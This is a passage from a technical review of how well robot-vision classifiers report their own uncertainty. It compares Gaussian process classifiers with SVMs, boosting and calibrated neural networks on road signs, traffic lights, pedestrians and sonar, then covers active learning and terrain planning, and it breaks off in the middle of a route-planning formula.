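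They published this result as two histograms, without averages. About 63% of the labelled segments outside the two training classes, building and ground, were trees, so the histograms mostly show how the classifiers responded to trees. The histograms also leave out new segments from the training classes, so readers can't tell how many familiar segments a robot would have to defer on to catch most of the unfamiliar ones.

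### Two known road signs and five unseen ones

Grimmett and colleagues ran a similar test on camera images in 2013, this time with five classifiers. The images came from a public benchmark of German road signs, described in detail in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). The benchmark contains 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign, taken from about ten hours of daytime video. In a 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional networks had already recognised 99.46% of the test images, compared with 99.22% for the best human. The Oxford group instead compared the kinds of classifier that roboticists commonly used at the time.

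Grimmett and colleagues arbitrarily chose the stop sign and the sign prohibiting lorries as the two known classes. They trained the five classifiers on 200 images of each sign and tested them on another 200 of each. All five had perfect precision, and their *F*₁ scores ranged from 0.982 for LogitBoost to 0.997 for the RBF SVM. The task was easy, since one sign is an octagon and the other a circle. In the competition, by contrast, many of the errors were confusions between signs of the same shape, such as two speed limits.

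They then retrained each classifier on all 800 images and tested it on five unseen signs: roadworks, right ahead, keep left, yield and a speed limit. They repeated this ten times, each time sampling new images and randomly selecting new small image patches for computing the features. The table gives the mean normalised entropy for each unseen sign, labelled A to E.

| Unseen sign | Squared exponential GPC | RBF SVM | Linear GPC | Linear SVM | LogitBoost |
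|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.504 | 0.313 | 0.245 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.487 | 0.310 | 0.286 | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| C | 0.723 | 0.306 | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.804 | 0.335 | 0.811 | 0.642 | 0.017 |
| E | 0.259 | 0.255 | 0.155 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

The best support for averaging comes from comparing classifiers with the same kernel. The GPC was more uncertain than the SVM on all five signs, both with the squared exponential (RBF) kernel and with the linear kernel. LogitBoost's highest mean uncertainty was 0.021, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.998 for a wrong label.

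The GPC's advantage varied greatly between signs, however. On sign E, the squared exponential GPC and the RBF SVM were nearly tied, with entropies of 0.259 and 0.255. At that entropy, a classifier assigns a probability of about 0.96 to one of the two known signs, even though the image shows neither. The GPC was far from fully uncertain on the other signs too. On sign A, for example, its entropy of 0.504 corresponds to a probability of about 0.89.

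The choice of kernel also affected the classifiers' confidence. The linear GPC was more confident than the RBF SVM on signs A, B and E, even though it averages over models. The two SVMs had almost the same mean entropy over all five signs, about 0.30, but the linear SVM's entropy ranged from 0.043 to 0.642 across the signs, while the RBF SVM's stayed between 0.255 and 0.335. The RBF SVM's entropy was therefore a poor indicator of how unfamiliar a sign was.

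Mean entropies also don't show how much entropy varies between images. On sign E, the standard deviation was 0.116 for the squared exponential GPC and 0.027 for the RBF SVM. If the entropies were roughly normally distributed, a limit of 0.2 would defer about 69% of the GPC's wrong answers and 98% of the SVM's. A limit of 0.4 would defer about 11% of the GPC's and almost none of the SVM's, so which classifier looks better depends on the limit.

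The 2013 paper did not report the entropies for familiar signs, which are needed to choose a sensible limit. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because a useless classifier that gave every image a probability of 0.5 would have had a mean entropy of 1 on all five unseen signs, the best possible result in the table.

### How many signs there really were

The training data were also less varied than the number of images suggests. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page, the benchmark's training images come in groups of 30, each group showing a single physical sign as the car approaches it. Grimmett and colleagues had 420 images of the sign prohibiting lorries, which would show only 14 physical signs.

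Stallkamp and colleagues kept all 30 images of each physical sign in the same part of the benchmark, because otherwise the training and test sets would not be statistically independent. Grimmett and colleagues did not mention doing this when they divided the images again. It was just possible, since seven signs provide 210 images and each part needed 200. But if they picked images at random, nearly every physical sign would have appeared in both parts. The near-perfect *F*₁ scores would then come partly from recognising the same signs at different distances.

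This problem limits how much one can learn from the ten repetitions. Each run trained on 400 of the 420 lorry images, so any two runs shared at least 380. The lorry signs therefore varied much less between runs than the image patches and stop signs did. The problem does not affect the unseen signs, which were absent from training.

### The road sign test repeated

In their 2016 extension, Grimmett and colleagues also plotted entropies for the two known signs, the main thing missing from the 2013 results. All the classifiers were confident on new images of those signs, so the GPCs were not simply uncertain about every image. This makes the 2013 finding that they were uncertain about unseen signs considerably more convincing. The histograms still did not measure how well any entropy threshold would separate known signs from unseen ones.

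The 2016 experiment used 40 repetitions and added the IVM and a random forest. All seven classifiers separated the two known signs perfectly. The table gives the lowest and highest mean entropy over the five unseen signs for the classifiers used in both experiments.

| Classifier | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential GPC | 0.259–0.804 | 0.546–0.934 |
| Linear GPC | 0.155–0.811 | 0.569–0.925 |
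| RBF SVM | 0.255–0.335 | 0.407–0.641 |
| Linear SVM | 0.043–0.642 | 0.177–0.705 |
| LogitBoost | 0.007–0.021 | 0.008–0.059 |

The GPCs had a larger advantage in this test. Both were more uncertain than both SVMs on every unseen sign, so the linear GPC no longer did worse than the RBF SVM. The IVM's mean uncertainty was very close to that of the squared exponential GPC. The random forest was usually about as uncertain as the GPCs, but on one sign its mean uncertainty was 0.394, slightly below the RBF SVM's 0.407, so averaging over many decision trees did not always produce more uncertainty than using a single decision boundary.

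Almost every entropy range was higher in the 2016 experiment than in the 2013 one, and the RBF SVM's two ranges did not overlap. This may be partly because the 2016 classifiers apparently trained on 200 images of each known sign, whereas the 2013 classifiers trained on 400. The change suggests that none of these entropies is a fixed property of a type of classifier.

In 2016, the squared exponential GPC's mean on one sign was reported as 0.751 with a standard error of 0.087, but the second figure is probably the standard deviation between runs. A standard error is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with 40 runs the standard deviation would have to be 0.55. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.751 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.43.

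The standard errors reported in 2013 were all below 0.0025. If the 2013 runs varied as much as the 2016 runs, a mean of ten runs would have had a standard error of about 0.03. The 0.004 gap between the squared exponential GPC and the RBF SVM on sign E would then be much too small to show that either classifier was better.

### Traffic lights in Paris

The traffic-light test is closer to what a car needs because it includes correct answers as well as mistakes. Its images came from a public video recorded in Paris. Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* as one of the first public data sets for the task, with 11,179 images and 9,168 labelled lights from a drive of about nine minutes.

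Grimmett and colleagues divided the video at frame 7,200, so that no physical traffic light appeared in both parts. They described no precaution this strict for the road signs. They also removed stretches in which the car was stationary and the lights did not change. They cut background windows of random size and position from places without a labelled light. They trained each detector on 500 lights and 500 background windows, and tested it on 1,000 of each.

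The table gives the results when the detectors had to label every window. The last two columns follow from the precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | *F*₁ | Missed lights | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential GPC | 0.976 | 0.909 | 0.941 | 91 | 22 |
| Linear GPC | 0.970 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 88 | 28 |
| RBF SVM | 0.982 | 0.931 | 0.956 | 69 | 17 |
| Linear SVM | 0.979 | 0.929 | 0.953 | 71 | 20 |
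| LogitBoost | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.945 | 72 | 36 |

Grimmett and colleagues described these results as commensurate. The *F*₁ scores were, but the GPCs missed between a fifth and a third more lights than the other detectors. The squared exponential GPC would have had to defer on at least 22 of its misses to have as few as an RBF SVM that never deferred. This deficit may have been due to chance. When the group repeated the test in 2016 with different training and test sets, the squared exponential GPC missed about 88 of 1,000 lights, the RBF SVM 80 and the linear SVM 90.

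Grimmett and colleagues compared the detectors' confidence by setting a limit on normalised entropy and counting the answers below it. They raised the limit from 0 to 1 and plotted four running totals: lights found, background correctly rejected, false detections and missed lights. At a limit of 1, all answers are counted and the totals match the table. At lower limits, the totals show what would happen if a car acted only on the more confident answers.

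The SVMs and LogitBoost had already made many of their mistakes at low entropy limits, while the GPCs reached similar numbers only at much higher limits. A car that deferred whenever entropy exceeded a low limit would therefore have acted on fewer mistakes with a GPC.

The GPCs were also less certain than the other detectors about many of the lights they found and the background windows they correctly rejected, so a low uncertainty limit would defer these correct decisions too. The group regarded this as the drawback of a more realistic assessment. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often a car can stop and look. As in the comparison of IVMs with different active sets, accepting fewer mistakes at a fixed limit is not evidence of better error ranking.

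### How far the traffic-light result extends

A nine-minute drive contains few independent examples. At 25 frames per second, a light in view for ten seconds appears in 250 images. The 1,000 test lights must therefore include many near-copies, and one light that is hard to detect could cause a large share of a detector's misses. All the images also come from a single drive in one city. Pavlitska and colleagues list later data sets with much more variety. One from 2016 has 119,231 labelled lights from several American cities in different weather and lighting, and one from 2018 has 232,039 from eleven German cities.

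Grimmett and colleagues followed the advice of the data set's makers and also left out yellow lights, partly hidden lights and any light labelled ambiguous, for example because of motion blur. These exclusions make the correct answers clearer, but they also remove many of the cases in which a detector ought to be uncertain. A few lights in the video had no label, so a random background window could in principle have contained one. If a detector had found that light, its correct answer would have been counted as a false detection.

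The test also simplifies the task by using equal numbers of lights and background windows, whereas a car searching a whole image would examine far more background. If there were 100 background windows for every light and the error rates stayed the same, the RBF SVM's precision would fall from 0.98 to about 0.35. The group argued in 2016 that maps and three-dimensional data can greatly reduce the area a car has to search, which would keep the ratio lower. Even so, random patches of road, sky and wall are probably easier to reject than the red tail lights a real detector encounters.

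### From confidence to decisions

In 2016, Grimmett and colleagues also calculated the total cost of each detector's decisions on traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. The simulated car followed the expected-cost rule, with a cost of 1 for a needless stop and between 1 and 10 million for a miss.

Fixing the gap in the SVMs' probabilities for the later correction especially helped the RBF SVM. On traffic lights, the linear SVM still had a higher cost than every other detector except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both SVMs made bad decisions, but less disastrous ones than before. The random forest avoided very costly errors on all three data sets, but only because it was generally underconfident.

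The correction also introduced two simulated classifiers for reference, each wrong on a quarter of its inputs. The first was equally likely to be wrong whatever its confidence, while the second, the ideal case, made all its mistakes at probabilities around 0.5. The second classifier's total cost was lower than or equal to the first's at every penalty. In plots of how errors accumulated with entropy, most of the real classifiers fell between these two. The GPCs were closest to the ideal classifier, while LogitBoost and the linear SVM were more like the first, whose confidence was uninformative.

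The correction found no consistent advantage in decision-making for the GPCs, but the traffic-light data could hardly show whether they had one at the highest penalties. If a car needlessly stopped for all 2,500 background windows in the 2016 test, the total penalty would be 2,500, whereas a single confident miss could add 10 million. The ranking of the detectors at the highest penalties could therefore depend on a single image.

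## Tests against calibrated detectors on pedestrians and sonar

The Oxford group fitted a sigmoid to its SVMs' scores on held-out data but used LogitBoost's probabilities uncorrected, so part of LogitBoost's extreme confidence might have been easy to remove. *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection* (Blair, Thompson and Robertson, 2014) compared GPCs with a boosted pedestrian detector, one of the best then available. It used held-out data to correct the detector's probabilities in two ways.

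### Fitting probabilities to boosted scores

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, had already shown why boosted trees need a correction. They tested AdaBoost, an older relative of LogitBoost, on eight two-class problems. In theory, a fixed sigmoid, the same one LogitBoost uses, should turn AdaBoost's score into a probability. This worked well when each tree had only one split. Larger trees can separate the training data perfectly, and the fixed sigmoid then pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

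For full-sized trees, the fixed sigmoid gave an average cross-entropy of 0.56, where lower is better. Training the trees to optimise their probabilities directly, as LogitBoost does, gave 0.50, and fitting Platt's sigmoid to held-out data gave 0.38. Even two-level trees, the size used in the pedestrian detector, were too complex for the fixed sigmoid to match a fitted one.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt's sigmoid because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The usual algorithm sorts the held-out examples from lowest to highest score and starts with each example's label, 0 or 1, as its probability. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never fall. If six examples in order of score have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so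 the result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new input gets the probability of the step on which its score falls.

With fewer than about 2,000 held-out examples, isotonic regression overfitted and Platt's sigmoid did better. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, which gives some inputs with different scores the same probability and so loses part of their ranking. Because it does not soften the labels as Platt's method does, it can assign a probability of exactly 0, which would cancel any penalty for a miss.

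### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a classifier is. To draw one, a researcher sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, then plots the share of inputs in each bin that belong to the class against the bin's average stated probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. If 100 detections have an average probability of 0.65 and only 50 of them are pedestrians, their point lies below the diagonal and the detector is overconfident in that range.

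Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a detector makes those 100 detections and 300 more with an average probability of 0.95, of which 285 are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04.

The Brier score needs no bins. In the version that Blair and colleagues used, it is

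$$\text{BS} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - p_i)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for background, and *p* is the stated probability of a pedestrian. The 2 comes from counting the squared error for both classes, so the score runs from 0 to 2 and lower is better. Many authors leave it out and get a range from 0 to 1. A correct detection with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.02, and a false one with the same probability contributes 1.62. A detector that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score exactly 0.5, whatever the images contained.

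### The pedestrian results

Blair and colleagues trained their detectors on INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, and tested them on 288 images containing 589 pedestrians. Each detector scanned each whole image in overlapping windows and described each window with 5,120 numbers for colour and edges. Software then removed duplicate detections of the same person. This is harder than the Oxford traffic-light test, which used equal numbers of lights and background windows.

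| Detector | Pedestrians found | False positives | Area under curve | Brier score | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, fixed sigmoid | 543 | 326 | 0.760 | 0.797 | 0.058 |
| AdaBoost, Platt | 527 | 93 | 0.834 | 0.331 | 0.058 |
| AdaBoost, isotonic | 521 | 64 | 0.807 | 0.346 | 0.061 |
| AdaBoost, then squared exponential GPC | 505 | 118 | 0.796 | 0.410 | not given |
| LogitBoost | 541 | 341 | 0.749 | 0.813 | 0.060 |
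| Squared exponential GPC | 529 | 1,030 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 142 |
| Linear GPC | 500 | 4,792 | 0.806 | 0.978 | 120 |
| Linear SVM, fixed sigmoid | 485 | 548 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.45 |

Platt's method more than halved AdaBoost's Brier score with no measurable increase in time. It also cut false positives from 326 to 93 but missed 16 more pedestrians. The underlying scores were the same, so the change in detections comes from moving the score at which the probability crosses 0.5.

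The squared exponential GPC found about as many pedestrians as AdaBoost with Platt scaling, but it had eleven times as many false positives and took about 2,400 times as long. Some of the difference in speed is because some detectors ran in C++ and others in MATLAB. The GPC's Brier score of 0.595 is worse than the 0.5 a detector would get by always predicting a probability of one half.

That score does not show that the GPC was overconfident. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues point out that detectors return different numbers of detections for the same image, which makes their calibration hard to compare. If Blair and colleagues averaged the Brier score over the detections each detector returned, as seems likely, much of the gap between the GPC and AdaBoost with Platt scaling comes from the GPC's many additional false positives. If each detector had given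 all its detections a probability equal to its precision, AdaBoost would have scored about 0.26 and the GPC about 0.45. Under the same assumption about averaging, the GPC gave its false positives only moderate probabilities, at most 0.67 on average, since a higher average would have pushed its score above 0.595.

The GPC's main success was the largest area under the curve, 0.865, which would normally mean the best ranking, but there is reason to distrust small differences in this column. Platt's sigmoid and the fixed sigmoid both preserve the order of AdaBoost's scores, so their areas should be identical on the same detections. They differ by 0.074, more than twice the GPC's lead over AdaBoost with Platt scaling. The two versions may have returned different detections, or many of the fixed sigmoid's probabilities may have reached 1 and become impossible to rank.

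Blair and colleagues also plotted the entropy of true and false detections separately. Isotonic regression came closest to the ideal, in which false positives are few and uncertain, but it was underconfident about real pedestrians. A system that deferred on uncertain detections would therefore have re-examined many people it had already found. Blair and colleagues suggested an entropy limit of 0.3, which they equated with a probability of 0.91. These values match only if entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, because the normalised entropy at that probability is 0.44.

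### Passing boosted detections to a GPC

Running a GPC on only a few windows reduces the computation required. Blair and colleagues used AdaBoost to find likely pedestrians, then used the squared exponential GPC to assign the probabilities. UDRC, the defence research collaboration that supported the work, recommended this design in a white paper, *Improving Reliability of Object Detectors*. According to the white paper, the two-stage detector lay closest to the diagonal of the reliability diagram and took a fraction of the time of running a GPC on the whole image.

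In the 2014 table, however, AdaBoost with Platt scaling did better than the two-stage detector on every measure reported for both. It found 22 more pedestrians, with 25 fewer false positives and a lower Brier score. In the 2014 paper's reliability diagram, both detectors did well at high probabilities.

That diagram covered only the detections left after duplicate removal. Blair and colleagues drew another for all the windows, in which Platt scaling and the GPC were comparable, especially near a probability of 1. Removing duplicates changes the mix of correct and incorrect detections, so probabilities that are well calibrated for windows may not be for the detections a robot acts on.

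### What the pedestrian test leaves open

The 2014 results weaken the case for GPCs on familiar data. If a robot needs a calibrated probability for an object like those in its training set, fitting two parameters to a boosted detector's scores can provide one with little extra work. The results also suggest that LogitBoost's overconfidence in the Oxford tests came partly from a missing calibration step, not only from choosing one decision boundary.

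The tests provide much less evidence about SVMs. In a 2015 paper on sonar, Blair and colleagues wrote that SVMs with Platt or isotonic fitting had been as reliable as GPCs in the pedestrian study. But the pedestrian study's 2014 table reports these methods only for AdaBoost. The one SVM in the table uses the fixed sigmoid and has a worse Brier score than the squared exponential GPC.

The pedestrian test also had no unseen class. The Oxford group had found the GPC's clearest advantage on unseen classes, even over SVMs with Platt's correction. Platt scaling and isotonic regression calculate a probability from the score alone, so an unfamiliar sign gets the same probability as a stop sign with the same score.

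### Unseen cylinders on the seabed

The 2015 study did include an unseen class. Its images came from synthetic aperture sonar, which builds detailed pictures of the seabed from sound echoes. They showed simple shapes that NATO researchers had placed on the seabed. Blair and colleagues trained one detector for truncated cones and another for wedges, and removed every window containing a cylinder from the training data. They then tested whether the detectors' uncertainty would reveal the cylinders.

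For each window they computed

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{2} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where *p*₁ is the cone detector's probability and *p*₂ is the wedge detector's. These probabilities come from separate detectors and need not sum to one, so *H* is not quite the normalised entropy of a single prediction. If both are 0.5, *H* is 1. If both are 0.02, as they might be on plain sand, *H* is only 0.23. The method flagged windows with *H* above 0.9, unless they overlapped an object that one of the detectors had already found.

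This rule can catch a cylinder that looks somewhat like both a cone and a wedge. It misses a cylinder that both detectors classify as background with high confidence, or that either detector classifies as its own shape with high confidence. The Oxford group worried most about the second kind of error.

In the main test set, Colossus 2 C, cylinders appeared 27 times. The RBF SVMs flagged 12 of these, with 17 false alarms. The linear SVMs flagged 24, but with 2,804 false alarms, more than 40 per image. The linear wedge detector found none of the 60 wedges in this test set, so its uncertainty was unlikely to help identify cylinders in particular.

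The 17 false alarms are far fewer than the 4,655 that the RBF wedge detector produced on its own. Most of the detectors' false alarms came from ripples in the sand, whose bright and dark bands resemble an object and its shadow. Blair and colleagues speculated that the cone and wedge detectors responded differently to the same ripples, so they were rarely both uncertain at once.

The second test set, Catharsis 2, had 168 images of more complex seabed but only one cylinder. Both kinds of SVM flagged the cylinder, the RBF version with 57 false alarms and the linear version with 2,640. One cylinder is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the results show that the number of false alarms varies with the seabed.

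These results cannot show whether a GPC would have done better, because the tests on cylinders included none. Blair and colleagues trained GPCs with a squared exponential kernel but left them out because these GPCs could not tell the classes apart even in training. The inputs were 2,088 normalised pixel values per window, and distance between raw images may have been a poor measure of similarity. Their linear GPC did work on the known shapes, finding 40 of the 54 cones in Colossus 2 C, but it raised 15,569 false alarms. The RBF SVM found 35 of the cones and raised 91 false alarms.

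Platt's method had also failed to calibrate the sonar SVMs. Blair and colleagues fitted the sigmoids on a fifth of the training data, but all the detectors were significantly overconfident on the test images. The ripples occurred mainly in the test set, so the fitting data did not reflect how often a high score would be wrong there.

### Calibrating neural networks

Deep networks soon replaced boosted trees in robot vision, and developers again corrected their probabilities after training. The standard method was temperature scaling, which fits a single number. Triebel helped develop a more flexible method that used a Gaussian process. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, fitted a latent function *g* to a trained network's logits *z*₁ to *z*_K:

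$$p_k = \frac{e^{g(z_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g(z_j)}}$$

With *g*(*z*) = *z*/*T*, this is temperature scaling. The Gaussian process also lets *g* be nonlinear. Its prior is that the network is already calibrated, so the outputs change little unless the held-out data show miscalibration. The method uses the same function for every class, so it needs less data when there are many classes.

Wenger and colleagues fitted each method to 1,000 held-out examples. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their Gaussian process method had a lower calibration error than every other correction for nine of 13 networks. For the network NASNet-A-Large, it reduced the error from 0.053 to 0.026, while temperature scaling left it at 0.052. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class, raised the error to 0.327. Each isotonic curve had on average only one positive example to fit, because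 there were as many classes as held-out images. On two-class problems, including laser scans of street scenes, the Gaussian process did not outperform isotonic regression, and Wenger and colleagues recommend a simple method for such tasks.

Unlike the Oxford GPC, this Gaussian process compares logits rather than inputs, so, like Platt scaling, it cannot identify an object as unfamiliar. Wenger and colleagues also assumed that all the data come from a single fixed distribution.

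They did connect calibration to something close to introspective capacity. They defined overconfidence *o* as a classifier's average confidence when it is wrong, and underconfidence *u* as its average doubt, or one minus confidence, when it is right. Their theorem states that

$$\left|\,o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})\,\right| \;\leq\; \text{expected calibration error}$$

Perfect calibration therefore fixes the ratio of *o* to *u* but not their size. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8 has *o* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.2. Another with the same accuracy could have *o* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.125, which is the same ratio, and would be less confident in its mistakes and more confident in its correct answers.

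Simple corrections have also worked well on object detectors. Kuzucu and colleagues tested them on a detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Isotonic regression fitted on COCO images reduced the detector's calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for a leading method that builds calibration into training. When they fitted it on photographs from another collection, the error rose to 14.2, worse than with no correction.

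Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. A detection usually counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this is a poor test for people in aerial infrared images. For a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high, an error of 2 pixels sideways and 1 vertically reduces the overlap to 0.30, so a detection that lies on the person counts as wrong. Training a detector to match its confidence to such labels made its calibration worse. Zhang and Su used a distance-based measure instead, and found that applying isotonic regression afterwards reduced the remaining error.

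### Calibration when conditions change

Deep networks can be overconfident in much the same way as the sonar detectors were on rippled sand. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 networks. At a medium level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, but the classifiers' confidence fell much less. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help. For the networks trained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it.

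*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that fitted calibration helped recent networks on familiar images and mild corruptions, but sometimes worsened their calibration under severe corruptions. This could happen if a network is underconfident on familiar images, because the correction would then also raise its confidence on severely corrupted images, where it is less accurate.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process classifier on top of the networks' features, which is perhaps the closest recent counterpart to the Oxford comparison. Under severe cloud, it had about half the calibration error of the ordinary classifier at similar accuracy. On clear images, its calibration error was three times the ordinary classifier's, 0.108 compared with 0.036. A classifier that was less confident on all images would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the Gaussian process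 was less confident because the cloudy images were unfamiliar. They had to use a linear kernel because a more flexible one gave unstable results.

On clear images, deferring on the least confident 10% of predictions improved the accuracy of the rest. This benefit shrank to almost nothing as the cloud thickened, because many wrong answers were as confident as the right ones. No order-preserving correction could fix this, because the confidence scores ranked errors poorly as well as being miscalibrated.

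Simulated cloud may not represent real changes well. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras, in eight classification tasks. For single networks, the most effective step was to add a small number of unrelated images to the calibration data. Photographs of textures worked even for medical scans, though adding them often worsened calibration on familiar images. For ensembles, the texture images tended to make calibration worse, and calibrating each network normally before averaging worked better. Ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models had the best calibration overall.

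Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each image according to its distance from the training images in the network's features. This is closer to the Oxford idea that confidence should depend on familiarity. The method improved calibration considerably on mammograms from a new scanner, worsened it for some methods on tissue samples, and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

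Weather and darkness affect the calibration of some driving detectors more than others. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the calibration error of the Faster R-CNN detector rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night, while detectors in the YOLO family kept low errors throughout.

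If a car can tell what the weather is, it can use a different correction for each condition. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used labelled images from each kind of weather to choose a separate confidence threshold for it, so that a YOLO detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. These thresholds met that limit in all the weather conditions of one data set, whereas a single threshold failed in fog. But staying within the limit meant accepting from 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image across the conditions in two data sets.

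In Taylor's alternative, the developer chooses how many false alarms, λ, to accept to avoid one missed object, instead of setting the number of misses. The detector then keeps a box whenever the box's calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1,000, this gives the threshold of 1/1,001 from the traffic-light example. Taylor estimates the probability with boosted trees that take the detector's outputs for each box as input.

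## Using uncertainty to ask for labels and plan routes

Besides rejecting doubtful answers, a robot can use a classifier's uncertainty to choose which images a person should label next, or to plan a route around ground that may be impassable. In 2012, Paul and colleagues suggested asking a person to label uncertain laser scans. Triebel and colleagues tested the idea on traffic lights in 2013.

Triebel and colleagues wanted to make semantic maps, which record the positions of things such as traffic lights, road signs and lane markings. Self-driving cars of the time depended on these maps, and people typically made them by hand for each route. The researchers wanted a classifier to find the traffic lights in recorded video and pass images with uncertain classifications to a person for labelling. The labelling happens after the drive, so no car has to wait for it.

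### The active learning loop

The program first trains an IVM, the sparse version of the Gaussian process classifier, on a small set of labelled image windows. The IVM classifies the next batch of 1,000 windows, and the program computes the normalised entropy of each prediction. It asks a person to label up to 50 of the windows with an entropy above 0.97, starting with the most uncertain. It then adds the newly labelled windows to the training set, retrains the IVM and moves on to the next batch.

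The program therefore shows the person only windows to label where the probability of a light is between about 0.4 and 0.6. If the IVM classifies a light as background with high confidence, the person doesn't see that window, and the mistake can be corrected only if later training changes the IVM's output.

Triebel and colleagues chose the limit of 0.97 by experiment. For avoiding individual mistakes alone, this limit would make sense only if asking a question were about 40% as bad as assigning a wrong label, since the chance of error at the limit is about 0.4. But each answer may also improve the classifier, and so the labels of many windows that the person never sees.

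### The crossover experiment

If an IVM learns faster than an SVM, it may be selecting more useful examples to label, or it may just be making better use of the labels it receives. Triebel and colleagues designed a crossover experiment to separate these explanations.

The researchers trained an IVM and an SVM on the same 200 lights and 200 background windows. Both then classified the same 1,000 new windows, half of them lights, and each selected up to 50 windows above the entropy limit. The researchers added each selection to the original data to make two training sets. They trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each set, then tested all four new classifiers on another 1,000 windows.

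The two new SVMs differed only in which classifier had selected their extra data, so any consistent difference in their performance must come from the selection. The same is true of the two IVMs. Over 100 repetitions, both kinds of classifier had higher precision and recall with the IVM's selection, a difference that was statistically significant at the 95% level. If each classifier's selection had suited only classifiers of its own kind, the SVM would have done better with the SVM's selection.

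The differences were small because the classifiers were already close to perfect. Triebel and colleagues plotted precision and recall on a scale from 0.95 to 1, so changing which labels were requested moved either score by less than 0.05. All the repetitions used the same Paris video as the earlier traffic-light test, so statistical significance does not show that the result would hold in another city.

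The two classifiers may also have received different numbers of labels. Each could select only windows whose uncertainty was above the limit, and an overconfident SVM would probably find fewer of them. Triebel and colleagues did not report how many each selected, so some of the IVM's advantage may have come from receiving more labels rather than more informative ones. Giving each classifier exactly 50 labels would have shown whether it did.

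### Learning curves and forgetting

A second experiment followed the loop over 11 epochs, or rounds of training and testing. It began with 50 lights and 500 background windows, and each batch kept that one-to-ten ratio. The IVM started with a lower *F*₁ score than the SVM, overtook it by epoch 2 and stayed ahead. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages over 100 runs did not overlap. Most of the improvement came in the first three epochs.

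Both classifiers learned faster from uncertain windows than from randomly chosen ones, probably in part because lights were rare. Only about one window in eleven involved a light, but the 27 windows the IVM was least certain about at the start all did. The 27 it was most certain about were all background, mostly plain surfaces such as tarmac. By epoch 3, the IVM was very confident about lights like those it had first been unsure of.

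The questions and the later test batches came from the same part of the video, so labelling one image of a light could help the classifier recognise other images of that light. This is useful for mapping one street, but the learning curves do not show how much the classifier would improve on a different street.

Every answer makes the training set larger, which eventually becomes a problem for a robot that keeps learning. Triebel and colleagues limited the set to 550 windows, the number it started with. After each round, the program ranked the windows by the entropy reduction that the IVM already uses to choose its active set, and deleted the lowest-ranked until 550 remained. The IVM with this limit had about the same *F*₁ scores as one that kept every window.

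This was only a mild test of forgetting, however, because the training set grew to no more than about 650 windows without the limit, so the program had to discard only about 100 over the whole experiment. Most of the original data were background windows, many of which were probably redundant. Triebel and colleagues also acknowledged that the method judges each window separately. It could therefore discard two windows that each seem dispensable, even when deleting both would lose important information.

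The experiments did not test the effect of human error, because the answers came from the data set's existing labels. A person would sometimes be wrong, perhaps especially about the blurred or unusual windows that are difficult for the classifier. Because an IVM favours points that contradict its current model, it might well keep a wrongly labelled point and discard correctly labelled ones.

### Planning over uncertain terrain

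Oxford roboticists had used Gaussian process classifiers for route planning before they began to call such classifiers introspective. In *Planning Most-Likely Paths From Overhead Imagery* (2010), Murphy and Newman planned routes across aerial photographs of Lisbon, the Australian desert and Tempe, Arizona. Their program divided each photograph into a grid and used colour to estimate the probability that each cell belonged to each of three classes, which in the cities were road, scrub and obstacle. The classifier had only 50 training points per class.

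A separate Gaussian process estimated what it would cost to cross each kind of terrain at each location. If *c* is the cost of crossing a cell at location *x*, and *t* is the kind of terrain, the program combined the two estimates as

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_t p(c \mid t, x)\, p(t \mid x)$$

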